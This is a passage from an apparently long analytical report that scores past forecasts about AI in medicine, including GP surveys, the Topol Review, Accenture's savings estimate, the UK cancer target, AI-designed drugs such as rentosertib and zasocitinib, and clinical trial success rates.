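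GPs were most confident about empathy, where 69% called their replacement "extremely unlikely". *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals* (Howcroft and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 15 studies that compared the empathy of the two. In 13 of them, raters found the chatbots' replies more empathic, and the average gap was about two points on a ten-point scale. Nearly all the replies were written, and the raters were often students, doctors or other people who had not asked the question. The comparison also favours chatbots when a busy doctor types only two lines to a stranger.

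So the GPs were probably wrong if empathic care means finding kind words, but these studies don't show whether they were wrong about other parts of it, such as sitting with somebody who has just had bad news. GPs in general have not changed their minds. In the 2026 survey by Blease and colleagues, only 6% of the GPs who answered the question picked empathy as one of the skills AI could most affect, while nearly half picked diagnostic problem-solving.

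### The Topol Review's timetable

In February 2019 a panel led by the American cardiologist Eric Topol forecast how technology would affect the National Health Service (NHS) workforce. Its report, Health Education England's *Preparing the healthcare workforce to deliver the digital future*, became known as the Topol Review. It ranks ten technologies, from telemedicine to gene editing, and includes a chart shaded to show how much of the workforce each was expected to affect between 2020 and 2040.

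Topol called the chart "a realistic appraisal of their timing" in a tweet reproduced in Links Medicus' *Preparing the Healthcare Workforce to Deliver the Digital Future* (2019). The chart can't be scored, although its bands, from under 20% of staff to 80% or more, look precise. The shading shows the "perceived magnitude of impact" on care, and the share of staff follows only "by inference". It is also unclear who counts as affected, such as a nurse who reads a software-drafted letter.

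The text contains firmer statements.

| Statement | Deadline | Resolution |
|---|---|---|
| All NHS trusts, the bodies that run hospitals, highly digital | End of 2023 | Failed |
| Telemedicine in routine use | February 2029 | Came true early |
| 90% of NHS jobs need some digital skills | February 2039 | Open |
| Technology assists clinical staff and does not replace them | February 2039 | Open |

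The first of these predictions came from an earlier review, which called it "reasonable to expect". The Topol panel strongly supported it as an ambition, so it could be classed as a wish under a stricter definition of a prediction. NHS England announced in November 2023 that 90% of trusts had electronic patient records. The other 10% were almost certainly not highly digital, since they lacked these records.

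The Review's definition of telemedicine includes telephone calls. In spring 2020, during the first wave of Covid-19, English GPs held nearly half their appointments by telephone, and the share settled at about a quarter after the pandemic. The prediction counts as a hit, nine years ahead of its deadline, although it came true because of a virus that the panel had no reason to foresee.

The Review also estimated how much staff time each technology could free. If speech recognition saved one minute in each of the 340 million GP consultations a year, it would free 5.7 million hours, the working time of 3,200 GPs. For radiology, the panel assumed that the country's 4,204 radiologists spend 60% of their time on images and that AI would save a fifth of that time, equivalent to the work of about 500 radiologists. Health Education England's *Topol Review FAQs* (2019) describes such figures as "first-order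 approximations". They are scenarios in which every hospital and surgery adopts the technology, with no date given, so they don't get a score, but the assumption of one minute saved per consultation can be tested.

### Note-taking software in trials and in surgeries

The software that came closest to the Review's idea is the "ambient scribe", which listens to a consultation and drafts a note for the doctor to correct and sign. An emergency department in north-east England had reported saving three minutes per patient with speech recognition, and the Review lowered this to one minute to be safe.

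Randomized trials have found smaller savings. In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, Lukac and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 238 doctors at the University of California, Los Angeles, to three groups. One used Microsoft's scribe, one used a rival called Nabla and one carried on as before. Nabla's users spent 9.5% less time on each note than the third group. Microsoft's users saved under 2%, which could easily be chance. Nabla's users would save a minute per note only if a note normally took more than ten minutes to write, about as long as an entire British GP appointment.

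Doctors used the scribe for only about a third of their patients, and those averages include the visits where they left it off, so the saving per use may be larger. A smaller trial by Afshar and colleagues, with 66 clinicians in Wisconsin, had better results. Burnout scores improved, and clinicians spent roughly half an hour less on documentation each day. Both trials tested products from 2024 or so, and the underlying models have improved a lot since. Neither trial was designed to test whether patients got better care.

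Doctors have started using generative AI without waiting for stronger evidence. The share of British GPs who use it in their clinical work was 20% in 2024, 25% in 2025 and 52% in January 2026. The last figure is probably somewhat high, because Blease and colleagues recruited GPs through a website and stopped at about 1,000 replies, which favours doctors who are comfortable online. Another survey, in 2025, found 28%. But the three yearly surveys recruited GPs in the same way, so the jump from 2025 to 2026 is probably real.

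Of the 522 AI users in the latest survey, 70% said AI had reduced their workload. About half of the users aged 56 or over saw no reduction. The table shows what the users did with AI, as a share of all 1,004 GPs.

| Use | Share of all GPs |
|---|---|
| Writing letters | 27% |
| Notes drafted during the consultation | 21% |
| Referrals | 16% |
| Notes written up afterwards | 16% |
| Suggesting possible diagnoses | 14% |
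| Treatment options | 14% |

The GPs of 2018 were therefore right that note-taking would be the first task to be automated. If they meant that it would be fully automated, they have been too hopeful so far, since doctors still have to check the draft, but their prediction runs until June 2028. Accenture and the Topol Review also listed automatic note-taking, so its spread was not a surprise.

None of these forecasters described doctors using a general chatbot that wasn't built for medicine. Two-thirds of the GPs who use generative AI use ChatGPT, while 46% use Heidi Health, a medical scribe. The Topol Review discussed language software mainly as voice assistants, dictation and a mental health triage bot. It assumed that the NHS would choose products after "robust clinical validation" and train its staff before introducing the products. But individual doctors adopted chatbots before the NHS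 did. Among GPs who use AI, 47% of locums, who move between practices, used it for possible diagnoses, compared with 21% of practice partners. The partners used it more for letters and notes.

Forecasters probably missed this because they were thinking about purchases, such as scanners and records systems, which are slowed by budgets, contracts and installation. Doctors can use a chatbot in a browser without any of these steps. That also makes it hard for a health service to supervise such use, or even count it, except by asking doctors.

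### Accenture's $150 billion

In 2017 the consulting firm Accenture estimated that ten uses of AI could "potentially create $150 billion in annual savings" for US healthcare by 2026. Accenture's *Artificial Intelligence* lists a value for each use, and the values add up to $148 billion.

| Use | Predicted yearly value | Evidence by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Robot-assisted surgery (orthopaedic only) | $40bn | The stated mechanism is too small |
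| Virtual nursing assistants | $20bn | No national measurement |
| Administrative work, such as dictation | $18bn | Trials of scribes show modest savings of time |
| Fraud detection | $17bn | No national measurement |
| Fewer dosage errors | $16bn | No national measurement |
| Connected machines | $14bn | No national measurement |
| Finding patients for clinical trials | $13bn | No national measurement |
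| Preliminary diagnosis | $5bn | Strong results in simulation, no measured savings |
| Automated image diagnosis | $3bn | Faster reading in trials, but more radiologists on higher pay |
| Cybersecurity | $2bn | No national measurement |

Accenture's claim, as worded, cannot be judged true or false, even after its deadline at the end of 2026. "Potentially" means that the claim could be true even if nobody saved the money, and a footnote defines the values as "estimated potential annual benefits", which need not be savings.

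The prediction can also be read as saying that AI would actually save about $150 billion a year. This is difficult to check because the official accounts of US health spending record only what was spent, not what was saved. Total spending exceeds $5 trillion a year and usually grows by more than 3%, so a single year's growth could hide a saving of this size. Checking the prediction would require measuring each use of AI separately and comparing hospitals that had the software with similar ones that didn't.

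The biggest item, $40 billion a year from surgical robots, still looks doubtful. Accenture credits the robots with shortening hospital stays by 21%. Suppose an orthopaedic patient would otherwise stay three days at $3,000 a day. The robot would save about $1,900, so saving $40 billion would take 21 million such operations a year, one for every 16 Americans. Accenture may have counted other benefits, such as fewer repeat operations. But even if each operation saved three times as much, surgeons would have to perform 7 million robotic operations on bones and joints a year, several times the number of hips and knees they replace.

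The third item rests on equally generous assumptions. Accenture expected tools such as voice-to-text transcription to save 17% of doctors' working time and 51% of nurses'. In the Los Angeles trial, the better scribe reduced the time doctors spent on notes by 9.5%, which is about 2% of their day if notes take up a quarter of it. The claim that virtual nursing assistants can save 20% of nurses' time comes from the website of Sense.ly, a company that sells one.

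Realized savings of $150 billion by 2026 therefore look very unlikely, although no measurement rules them out. The document is more plainly wrong about market growth. It says the market for health AI would grow more than tenfold "in just the next five years", but its chart shows that growth taking seven years, from $600 million in 2014 to $6.6 billion in 2021. At the stated rate of 40% a year, the market would grow a little over fivefold in five years. Accenture sells advice on adopting AI, and each of these errors makes AI look like a better investment.

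Accenture's ranking of the savings has held up better than its totals. It predicted $8 billion from the two diagnosis items, about 5% of the total, at a time when Hinton and others were talking mainly about diagnosis. It predicted more than twice as much from paperwork, which is what GPs now use AI for most.

### 22,000 fewer cancer deaths

Governments have promised that AI would save lives as well as money. The UK government's *PM to set out ambitious plans to transform outcomes* (20 May 2018) predicted that by 2033 about 22,000 fewer people would die of cancer each year. Computers would compare people's genes, habits and medical records with national data to identify those likely to have early cancer. At least 50,000 people a year would then have prostate, ovarian, lung or bowel cancer diagnosed early instead of late.

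This claim gives a number and a date for an outcome, which is rare, but press reports of the speech show that its meaning is not entirely clear. According to Holyrood's *Artificial intelligence could save lives of 22,000 cancer patients a year*, the earlier diagnoses "could" mean 22,000 fewer people dying within five years of diagnosis. On that reading, the test is how many of the people diagnosed in 2033 survive for five years, which statisticians can't know until 2038, although they will be able to count the cancer deaths of 2033 in 2034.

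The five-year version is also much easier to meet without helping anyone. Suppose a man will die of lung cancer in 2036 whatever doctors do. If they find it in 2033, he dies within five years of diagnosis. If software finds it in 2030, he counts as a five-year survivor, though he has not lived any longer. Earlier detection also raises the survival rate by finding some cancers that would never have killed the patient, particularly prostate cancers. Neither effect changes the number of deaths per year, so the government's own wording is the better criterion.

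That wording lacks a starting point, however. Fewer than in 2018, or fewer than there would otherwise have been in 2033? Genomics England's *Response to the Prime Minister’s speech on artificial intelligence* puts the reduction at around 10%, which implies a total of some 220,000 deaths. About 165,000 people a year were dying of cancer in the UK in 2018, so the 10% seems to refer to a higher number projected for 2033, when the population will be larger and older. If so, the target could be met while the number of deaths went up. A workable criterion would name the projection:

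> In 2033, at least 22,000 fewer people in the UK died of cancer than official projections made in 2018 had implied.

Even this would credit AI with preventing cancer deaths that were prevented by other things, including new drugs and the decline of smoking. That favours the forecaster, as the rules require.

Progress should appear as a shift from late to early diagnosis years before deaths fall. If the increase were steady from 2018 to 2033, about 20,000 of the 50,000 extra early diagnoses would have arrived by 2024. According to NHS England, the share of cancers found at stage one or two rose by about three percentage points between the years just before the pandemic and 2024. With roughly 350,000 new cases a year in England, that is about 10,000 more early diagnoses a year, counting all cancers and all causes of the increase. England is behind a steady pace, though that may be too strict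 a test, since new methods often spread slowly at first and then quickly.

Little of that improvement can be due to the system the government described. The English trial that used AI to reorder the queue for chest X-rays is the most relevant test, and it did not measurably speed up diagnosis. It tested a different method from the one in the speech, but people whom software flags as high-risk will join the same queue for a scan. The prediction can't be scored until the figures for 2033 appear, but on present evidence it will probably fail.

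The speech also set an earlier deadline: by 2030, Britain would use data and AI to "transform" the prevention, early diagnosis and treatment of cancer, diabetes, heart disease and dementia, The Engineer reported. It set no numerical target for this, so ministers and their opponents will be able to disagree in 2030 about whether the prediction came true, with no measure to settle the matter.

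## Predictions of when AI-designed drugs would arrive, and how many

Some forecasts about new drugs are easier to score than forecasts about money or lives saved, because a regulator's approval is public and dated. Others depend on what counts as an "AI-designed" drug, which forecasters seldom define. On some definitions, the first one had already reached patients by December 2026, while on others it was still years away.

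### Where computers enter drug discovery

Most drugs work by attaching to a target, usually a protein involved in the disease, and changing what it does. To choose a target, researchers use computers to search genetic data, tissue samples and published papers for proteins that seem to drive the disease. To find a molecule that fits the target, they use software to screen a library of candidates or generate new ones. Some researchers instead use computers to look for a new use for an old drug (repurposing), which can save years because doctors already know a lot about its safety.

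All of this happens before the first human trial. Discovery takes only about the first four years of a process that lasts a decade or more, according to *Evolving Drug Discovery* (2026), an article on the biotech investing blog LifeSciVC. If AI shortens discovery from four years to one, a drug that would normally take 12 years arrives after nine, provided it is among the minority that work in patients.

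### The revolution of 1981

Fortune's October 1981 cover showed a drug that Merck had designed on a computer, with the words "The Next Industrial Revolution", according to the magazine's 2025 article on Recursion. The cover gave no date for this revolution, so the prediction gets no score.

If the cover meant that computers would help chemists design useful drugs, its prediction had come true by the mid-1990s. Chemists used computer models of the target's three-dimensional shape to help design Merck's own dorzolamide, a glaucoma drug that US regulators approved in 1994.

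If the prediction meant that the industry would become far more productive, as the word "revolution" suggests, it was badly wrong. The number of new drugs per billion dollars of research has halved roughly every nine years for about seven decades, according to Fortune. At that rate, it fell to about a thirtieth of its 1981 level by 2025. Jack Scannell, who named the trend Eroom's Law (Moore's Law, about ever-faster computer chips, spelled backwards), mainly blames poor understanding of biology. Drug companies have already treated the easier diseases, and for the rest the laboratory models "all too frequently give us the wrong answer". Designing a molecule that fits its target better helps little if blocking that target does nothing for the patient.

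### Recursion's 100 treatments

Recursion, which Chris Gibson co-founded in 2013, tried to find drugs without knowing the target in advance. Its robots treat small samples of human cells with different compounds and photograph them. Software then looks for compounds that make diseased cells resemble healthy ones.

Gibson's promise of 100 drugs in 10 years survives in several wordings. In a press release about two new chemists, Recursion's *Medicinal Chemistry Leaders Drs. Phil Carpino and Mike Genin Form New Chemistry*, he spoke of "our goal of 100 treatments by 2025". The investment firm DCVC described the company's mission as "curing 100 diseases in the next 10 years" when it led a funding round, which Recursion dates to September 2017. The press release is the better source for scoring, because it has Gibson's own words and an explicit year. A "goal" could be only a wish, but he also said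 that the new chemists would "enable us to cross the finish line", which sounds like an expectation. "Treatments" could mean approved drugs or something less, so the criterion is generous:

> By 31 December 2025, Recursion had at least 100 drugs that regulators had approved or that people were taking in clinical trials.

In early 2025 Recursion had no approved drugs and eight in trials. Even counting every laboratory project, the total was only twenty-something, so the prediction failed by any of these counts. DCVC's version technically stays open until September 2027, but Recursion would have to cure about one disease every three days to meet it.

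Gibson's promise of about 100 drugs was foreseeably far too high. The FDA approves around 50 new drugs a year, so he was promising the equivalent of two years of approvals for the entire industry. If one drug in ten that enters trials wins approval, Recursion would have needed to start trials of about 1,000. Gibson also often told his team that if only 80% of their drugs failed in trials, they would be twice as good as the industry. Even at that failure rate, they would have needed to test about 500. Recursion first got permission to run a trial in July 2018, for a molecule it had licensed from someone else.

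Its most advanced drug, REC-994, began with Gibson's work as a doctoral student, when he used image software to look for compounds that might treat cerebral cavernous malformation, a disease of the brain's blood vessels that can cause bleeding and strokes. He found two, and one of them, a known compound called Tempol, became REC-994. In a phase 2 trial with 62 patients, the drug appeared safe and brain scans showed a possible effect, but neither doctors nor patients reported any improvement. Further data in February 2025 suggested that patients were functioning better, though the difference could have been due to chance. Gibson told Fortune that month that he was encouraged.

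Recursion dropped the drug in May. Endpoints News reported the wider cuts in *Recursion cuts nearly half of its pipeline, including its most advanced program*. The company then laid off a fifth of its staff, and Gibson stepped down as chief executive that November. In a later blog post, he called the 100 drugs a "maximalist bet" that was wrong "not in direction, but in timeline", according to Fierce Biotech's *After a decade of hype, Najat Khan is bringing Recursion back down*. Hinton defended his forecast about radiologists similarly. The defence is weaker for Gibson, because he had predicted little beyond the number and the date. With no approved drug yet, it isn't clear that he was right about the direction either.

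Recursion can point to gains in drug discovery. Its new chief executive, Najat Khan, told Fierce Biotech that the company makes about 330 compounds for every one that reaches a trial, compared with between 2,500 and almost 5,000 for the industry. The company took 18 months to move a cancer drug, REC-1245, from an idea about a target to the last laboratory and animal studies before human trials. Recursion (2026) told investors that by August 2026 it also had clearance to test another drug, REC-7735, in people. These are the company's own figures, and they all concern the stage before anyone knows whether a drug helps patients.

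### Exscientia and the first AI-designed drug in a trial

In January 2020, the British company Exscientia announced that a drug called DSP-1181 was about to enter a phase 1 trial in Japan. Exscientia had designed it with the Japanese company Sumitomo Dainippon Pharma to treat obsessive-compulsive disorder. The companies presented it as the first AI-designed drug to reach human trials and said they had found it in less than 12 months, compared with a typical four and a half years.

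Exscientia's founder, Andrew Hopkins, told the BBC that by the end of the decade "all new drugs could potentially be created by AI". The words "could potentially" make this prediction as hard to score as Accenture's forecast of $150 billion in savings.

If Hopkins meant that all new drugs *would* come from AI by the end of 2030, the result depends on what counts as coming from AI. If software has to have designed the molecule, the forecast will almost certainly fail, because most drugs that can win approval by 2030 were already in trials by 2026, and few of those came from AI. If it is enough that chemists used some machine learning along the way, the forecast could turn out to be nearly right. Companies now use such tools routinely, and Fortune found many that already credit them with saving time and money. But "created by AI" would be a strange way to describe a drug whose chemists only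 used some machine learning.

Sumitomo stopped work on DSP-1181 after phase 1 because the results did not meet its criteria. One such failure is weak evidence against AI design, since about three in ten drugs fail at that stage. Exscientia, once worth $3 billion, merged with Recursion in 2024. Khan, who led the merger, wanted Exscientia's skill in chemistry because a company needs it to turn good ideas about biology into molecules.

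Whether DSP-1181 was the first AI-designed drug in trials also depends on the definition. Quartz gives that title to a lung drug from Insilico and dates the milestone to 2023, three years after DSP-1181 entered trials. Insilico makes the narrower claim that its drug was the first for which AI had found both the target and the molecule.

### An arthritis drug for COVID-19

The most successful idea in this group involved an existing drug. BenevolentAI, a London company, had built a large database of links between drugs, proteins and diseases, partly by using software to extract them from scientific papers. In January 2020 its researchers searched the database for approved drugs that might work against the new coronavirus.

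Richardson and colleagues were interested in AAK1, a human protein that helps viruses get into cells. The database held 378 compounds that block it. Of these, 47 were approved medicines and six blocked the protein strongly. One of the six was baricitinib, Eli Lilly's pill for rheumatoid arthritis, and an ordinary dose seemed high enough to have an effect. The drug also reduces inflammation, which was damaging patients' lungs. They proposed testing it in a letter to The Lancet on 4 February 2020, a week before the disease was named COVID-19.

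> A large randomized trial showed that COVID-19 patients benefited from baricitinib.

Trials soon met this criterion. In the largest, the British RECOVERY trial, 12% of about 4,100 hospital patients who were offered baricitinib died within 28 days, compared with 14% of about 4,000 who got usual care alone. The FDA allowed emergency use of the drug in November 2020 and fully approved it for certain hospital patients in May 2022.

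Whether this counts as a correct prediction is less clear. Richardson and colleagues suggested a trial but did not say the drug would work. They gave no deadline, although a proposal made during an epidemic implies a fairly short one. On a strict reading, their suggestion was advice and gets no score, though a looser reading would count it as a hit.

The software deserves some of the credit, but it is hard to say how much. People chose the question and judged the answers. The search was for a drug that would keep the virus out of cells, and the trials don't show whether baricitinib does that. Most of its benefit probably came from reducing inflammation, because dexamethasone, a steroid that also dampens the immune system, reduced deaths in similar patients. Scientists also proposed dozens of old drugs in early 2020, including hydroxychloroquine, which failed. With so many proposals, at least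 one was likely to be right, though BenevolentAI's reasoning was more specific than most.

BenevolentAI had less luck with its own drugs. Its most advanced one, for eczema, brought patients no improvement in a phase 2a trial in 2023. The company's shares fell by more than 80%, and by early 2025 a business once worth $2 billion was worth about $13 million. The US company Verge Genomics had a similar disappointment with a drug for ALS, a fatal disease of the nerves that control muscles. The drug did not get past an early trial, according to Bilodeau (2026), in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*

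| Discontinued drug | Disease | What AI mainly contributed | Last trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSP-1181 (Exscientia and Sumitomo) | Obsessive-compulsive disorder | The molecule | Phase 1 |
| REC-994 (Recursion) | Cerebral cavernous malformation | A new use for a known compound | Phase 2 |
| BEN-2293 (BenevolentAI) | Eczema | The target | Phase 2a |
| VRG50635 (Verge) | ALS | The target | Early-stage trial |

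A list of failures can't show how often AI drugs fail. But in three of the four cases, AI had supplied the biological idea that a certain target or compound would matter in a certain disease. Scannell regards this part as the bottleneck.

### Insilico's quick start and slow trials

Insilico Medicine's rentosertib has got further than any of those four. It is a pill that blocks a protein called TNIK, and it is meant to treat idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars and stiffens the lungs and typically kills patients within a few years. Both the target and the molecule came from generative AI, according to the trial paper summarized in AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026), and one of the trial's lead investigators says nobody had linked TNIK to fibrosis before. Rentosertib therefore counts as AI-designed under almost any definition.

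Insilico has boasted most about speed. Fortune reports that the company took the molecule from concept to human trials in 18 months, compared with an industry average of four and a half years. According to Insilico's own announcements, the project took 18 months to produce a candidate ready for safety testing and just under 30 months to reach phase 1, which is still faster than that average. Fortune seems to have confused the two milestones.

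The later stages have taken about as long as they do for other drugs.

| Stage of rentosertib | Date |
|---|---|
| Search for a target begins | About 2019 |
| Phase 1 | Early 2022 |
| Phase 2a results | November 2024 |
| First patient in phase 3 | September 2026 |
| Main phase 3 results | October 2029 (expected) |

If the last date holds, the human trials will have taken about three times as long as everything before them. Better software can't shorten the trials much, because phase 3 has to follow each patient for a year to see whether their lungs get worse.

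The phase 2a trial had 71 patients in China and lasted 12 weeks. Lung capacity, the amount of air a patient can breathe out after a full breath, rose by an average of 98.4 mL on the highest dose and fell by 20.3 mL on placebo. The difference of almost 119 mL would be valuable if it lasted, since untreated patients commonly lose about 200 mL a year. But the trial divided its patients among a placebo and three dosing schedules, so each average comes from only about 18 people, and Fortune reported that the results were not statistically significant. The trial mainly tested safety, and 12 weeks is short for a disease that develops over years. Alex Zhavoronkov, Insilico's founder, called the results "a critical milestone in AI-powered drug discovery", but they did little more than justify a bigger trial.

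The bigger trial is under way, with about 320 patients at 47 Chinese centres. A lead investigator expects approval three to four years after the start of phase 3, "if all goes well" in the tracker's paraphrase. Three years would be September 2029, a month before the main results are due, so only four years looks realistic. By the rule for ranges, the deadline is September 2030, which leaves 11 months after the results for the application and the regulator's review. Later approval will count as a miss despite the hedge, as with Hassabis's "hopefully".

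Another company, Generate Biomedicines, could be first. It began phase 3 trials of an asthma antibody, GB-0895, in January 2026 and expects the main results in late 2028 or early 2029. The company says it "optimized" the antibody using AI, for instance to bind more tightly to a known target. GB-0895 would not count for anyone who requires AI to have found the target.

### Zasocitinib and a label its inventors don't want

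The drug closest to US approval is zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill that Takeda bought from Nimbus Therapeutics for $4 billion. In two phase 3 trials, 69% to 71% of patients on zasocitinib had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 11% to 13% on placebo. In a direct comparison with Sotyktu, a rival pill with the same target, 35% of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 14% on Sotyktu, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026). The FDA has given zasocitinib a priority review and should decide by mid-March 2027.

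Takeda's own forecast about the drug was correct. When it announced the phase 3 results in December 2025, it planned to apply for approval from fiscal year 2026, which began in April, according to Takeda's *Zasocitinib*. The FDA had accepted the application by mid-September. The prediction was easy to make because Takeda already had the trial results and largely controlled the outcome.

Much of the press treats zasocitinib as an AI drug. Reuters ran the headline *Takeda’s AI-crafted psoriasis pill succeeds in late-stage studies* (2025), and BioSpace went slightly further with *Takeda's AI-designed pill bests BMS' Sotyktu in head-to-head psoriasis trial*. Graham Heap, who leads the programme at Takeda, told Dermatology Times that AI lets researchers "massively increase" the number of compounds they design and screen.

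Nimbus is much less enthusiastic about the label. Its research president, Peter Tummino, told PharmaVoice in September 2026 that he would not call a molecule dating from 2020 the "first AI-approved drug", according to AIAIAI.FYI. A year earlier, he had described AI as "just a tool" (Hollan 2025, in *Computational Chemistry in Drug Discovery*).

The dispute is partly about what Nimbus's software did. Its main method was physical simulation, which uses the forces between atoms to calculate how tightly a molecule will bind to its target. Machine learning instead predicts binding strength from examples of molecules that chemists have already tested. A trained model is much faster than simulation, but it needs more examples and is unreliable for molecules unlike those it was trained on. Chemists therefore often combine the two, simulating a few hundred molecules, training a model on the results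 and using it to assess thousands more. Nimbus used both methods to assess more than 13,000 compounds. It has not published a breakdown, so nobody outside the company can tell whether machine learning contributed more than simulation.

Tummino's account is more credible than Takeda's here, because drug companies usually gain by exaggerating AI's role and he played it down. He does have some stake, though, since Nimbus promotes its simulations and its scientists. His point about 2020 is weak on its own, because Exscientia was already advertising an AI-designed drug that year.

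Nimbus did not use software to discover what drives psoriasis either. Tummino says the company deliberately picks targets that other researchers have already validated and tries to make better molecules for them. He worries that companies that use AI mainly to go faster will choose easy targets over important ones, and that more of their drugs will then fail in phase 2. Zasocitinib's success is therefore good evidence that computers help chemists design molecules, though Merck's chemists could already have made that claim in the 1990s. It provides no evidence that AI can find new causes of disease.

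In 2017 the drug company Celgene got an option on the programme, with a price of $400 million, a tenth of what Takeda later paid, according to Nimbus's chief executive, Keiper (2023). Nimbus's founders had originally planned to spend $10 million and have five drug candidates within two years. They got one candidate in five years, for $50 million, though Keiper notes that this sum also paid for the technology and other projects. The plan was not a public prediction, so it gets no score, but it shows how far an optimistic timetable can be from what happens, even at a company that ended up with an excellent drug.

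### China's AI-assisted COVID-19 pill

In 2026 China's drug regulator conditionally approved a pill for adults with mild or moderate COVID-19, developed by Westlake University in Hangzhou and its partners. Conditional approval lets a company sell a drug before it has all the usual evidence. The newspaper 科技日报, in *我国首款AI辅助创新药获批上市* (2026), described the pill as the first original drug in China to win approval after AI-assisted development. The pill took three and a half years to go from discovery to the end of trials. That is very fast, although COVID-19 drugs can be tested quickly because most patients recover within days.

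The pill blocks an enzyme that the virus needs to copy itself. Other companies were already making drugs against this enzyme, so AI did not find the target. The researchers started with a library of 49 billion compounds, each tagged with a piece of DNA that identifies it. A laboratory screen cut these to a little over 100, with AI helping to choose the conditions and the comparison compounds. Chemists would normally have made and tested all of those, but an AI model picked nine, and six of the nine blocked the enzyme strongly. The researchers chose one, WLU6937, and spent two years optimizing it. They used the model to suggest what to try next and retrained it on each round of results.

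Six out of nine is hard to judge because there is nothing to compare it with. All of the 100 or so compounds had already passed the screen, so nine picked at random might also have included several good ones. The researchers also concluded that WLU6937 was the best of the 49 billion, which they can't really know after making so few of them. Huang Jing, a Westlake biologist on the project, makes the more careful claim that AI took a substantial part in several key steps, and says it has not yet transformed drug development as a whole.

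### When the first AI-designed drug won approval

Many predictions resemble this invented one: "A regulator will approve an AI-designed drug by the end of 2026." Whether it counts as correct depends on what "AI-designed" means.

| What counts as AI-designed | First approval | Verdict on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chemists used computer models of the target | Dorzolamide or earlier, by 1994 | True before anyone would have bothered to predict it |
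| AI suggested a new use for an old drug | Baricitinib for COVID-19, full US approval in 2022 | True |
| AI helped select or improve a new molecule, and any regulator counts | Westlake's pill, conditionally approved in 2026 | True |
| The same, but only full FDA approval counts | None yet, zasocitinib possible in March 2027 | Almost certain to fail |
| Machine learning did most of the work on the molecule | Disputed, possibly Westlake's pill | Cannot be decided |
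| AI found both the target and the molecule | None yet, rentosertib possible around 2030 | Almost certain to fail |

The definitions in the first two rows are too loose for most purposes. A method that Merck used decades ago is not what people now mean by AI, and baricitinib wasn't designed with AI, since it was already on sale for arthritis when BenevolentAI selected it. The last row is too strict for a prediction that mentions only design, because choosing a target is a separate task. The other three definitions are reasonable, but each gives a different verdict.

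These cases also show a problem with the rule of giving each prediction the reading most favourable to the speaker. Suppose an optimist predicted that a regulator would approve an AI-designed drug by the end of 2026, and a sceptic predicted that none would. The optimist's favourable reading includes Westlake's pill and the sceptic's excludes it, so both predictions would be scored as correct even though they contradict each other. When two forecasters make opposite predictions in the same terms, the scorer has to apply one definition to both and, if the choice of definition changes the result, publish the scores under each.

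The choice of definition affects fewer of the real predictions than the table might suggest. Gibson's prediction of 100 treatments failed even with every laboratory project included. Baricitinib helped COVID-19 patients regardless of whether it counts as an AI drug. Hopkins's forecast for 2030 depends most on the definition, because it requires every new drug to count as "created by AI", and a loose enough definition could include nearly all of them.

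Forecasters could avoid the argument over what counts as an AI-designed drug by naming a drug, a regulator and a type of approval. For example, "The FDA will approve zasocitinib by 31 March 2027" can be scored without deciding whether AI designed the drug. If the FDA does approve it by then, some headlines will probably call it the first AI-designed drug, and Nimbus will probably continue to dispute that description.

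## Testing drug predictions against the usual odds of clinical trials

Anyone could have checked Chris Gibson's promise of 100 drugs in ten years without knowing anything about AI. They needed to know only how often drugs in general pass each phase of trials and how long the trials take, and the industry had published figures on both.

### The odds at each phase

Most published success rates come from Biomedtracker, a commercial database that follows drugs through their trials. A drug passes a phase when its developer moves it on to the next one. In the table, the figures for 2011–20 come from a 2021 study by BIO, the US biotechnology trade association, and those for 2014–23 from Chancellor (2024), in *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?*

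| Stage | Passed, 2011–20 | Passed, 2014–23 |
|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 52.0% | 47.3% |
| Phase 2 | 28.9% | 28.0% |
| Phase 3 | 57.8% | 55.0% |
| Regulator's review | 90.6% | 91.8% |
| All four | 7.9% | 6.7% |

The bottom row is the product of the other four. For the earlier period, 0.520 × 0.289 × 0.578 × 0.906 is 0.079, so about 8 of every 100 drugs that enter phase 1 are approved. Gibson made his promise before the 2021 figure came out, but BIO had published a similar one, 9.6%, in 2016.

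At the same rates, a drug entering phase 2 has about a 15% chance of approval, and one entering phase 3 has about 52%. The odds also vary a lot by disease. Chancellor puts the chance of approval from phase 1 at 17.0% for skin diseases but only 4.7% for cancer and 4.5% for respiratory diseases.

A drug typically takes about ten years to get from its first human trial to approval, according to Chancellor, and the 2021 BIO study put the average at 10.5 years. In theory, the three phases can take as little as six or seven years, but companies also wait between trials and then wait for the regulator. *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* (Roland, 2026) reports that development times in 2025 matched the longest of the past decade. This was mainly because trials took longer, partly due to slow recruitment, and the gaps between them grew.

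### What 100 approvals would have taken

At a success rate of 7.9%, a company that wants 100 approvals has to put about 1,270 drugs into phase 1. At the 2016 rate, it would need about 1,040. The whole industry started 1,456 phase 1 trials in 2016, according to IQVIA Institute (2024), and some of those tested drugs that people had already taken in earlier trials.

This calculation somewhat overstates the difficulty of keeping the promise, because Biomedtracker counts each pairing of a drug and a disease separately. A drug that fails in two diseases and succeeds in a third counts as one success out of three, even though it reaches patients. But the correction would have to be very large to make the promise achievable. Insilico, one of the most productive AI companies, had received permission to test 13 drugs in people by April 2026, according to IntuitionLabs' *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical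 Trials 2026* (2026). That is roughly three a year since its first trial. A company that kept up that pace for ten years would start testing about 30 drugs in people and could expect two or three approvals, most of them after the ten years ended.

Trial timelines made the prediction even less plausible than success rates did. To be approved by the end of 2025, a drug that takes ten years to get through trials and win approval had to enter trials by the end of 2015, more than two years before Recursion got permission for its first trial. Some drugs are much faster, such as Westlake University's COVID-19 pill, so it was reasonable to allow for one or two exceptions, but not 100.

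On the generous reading, drugs still in trials also count. If a drug spends four or five years in trials on average before it fails or is approved, a company must start trials of 20 to 25 drugs every year to have 100 in trials at once. No AI company has come close to that rate, and a start-up that had never run a trial was unlikely to be the first to reach it.

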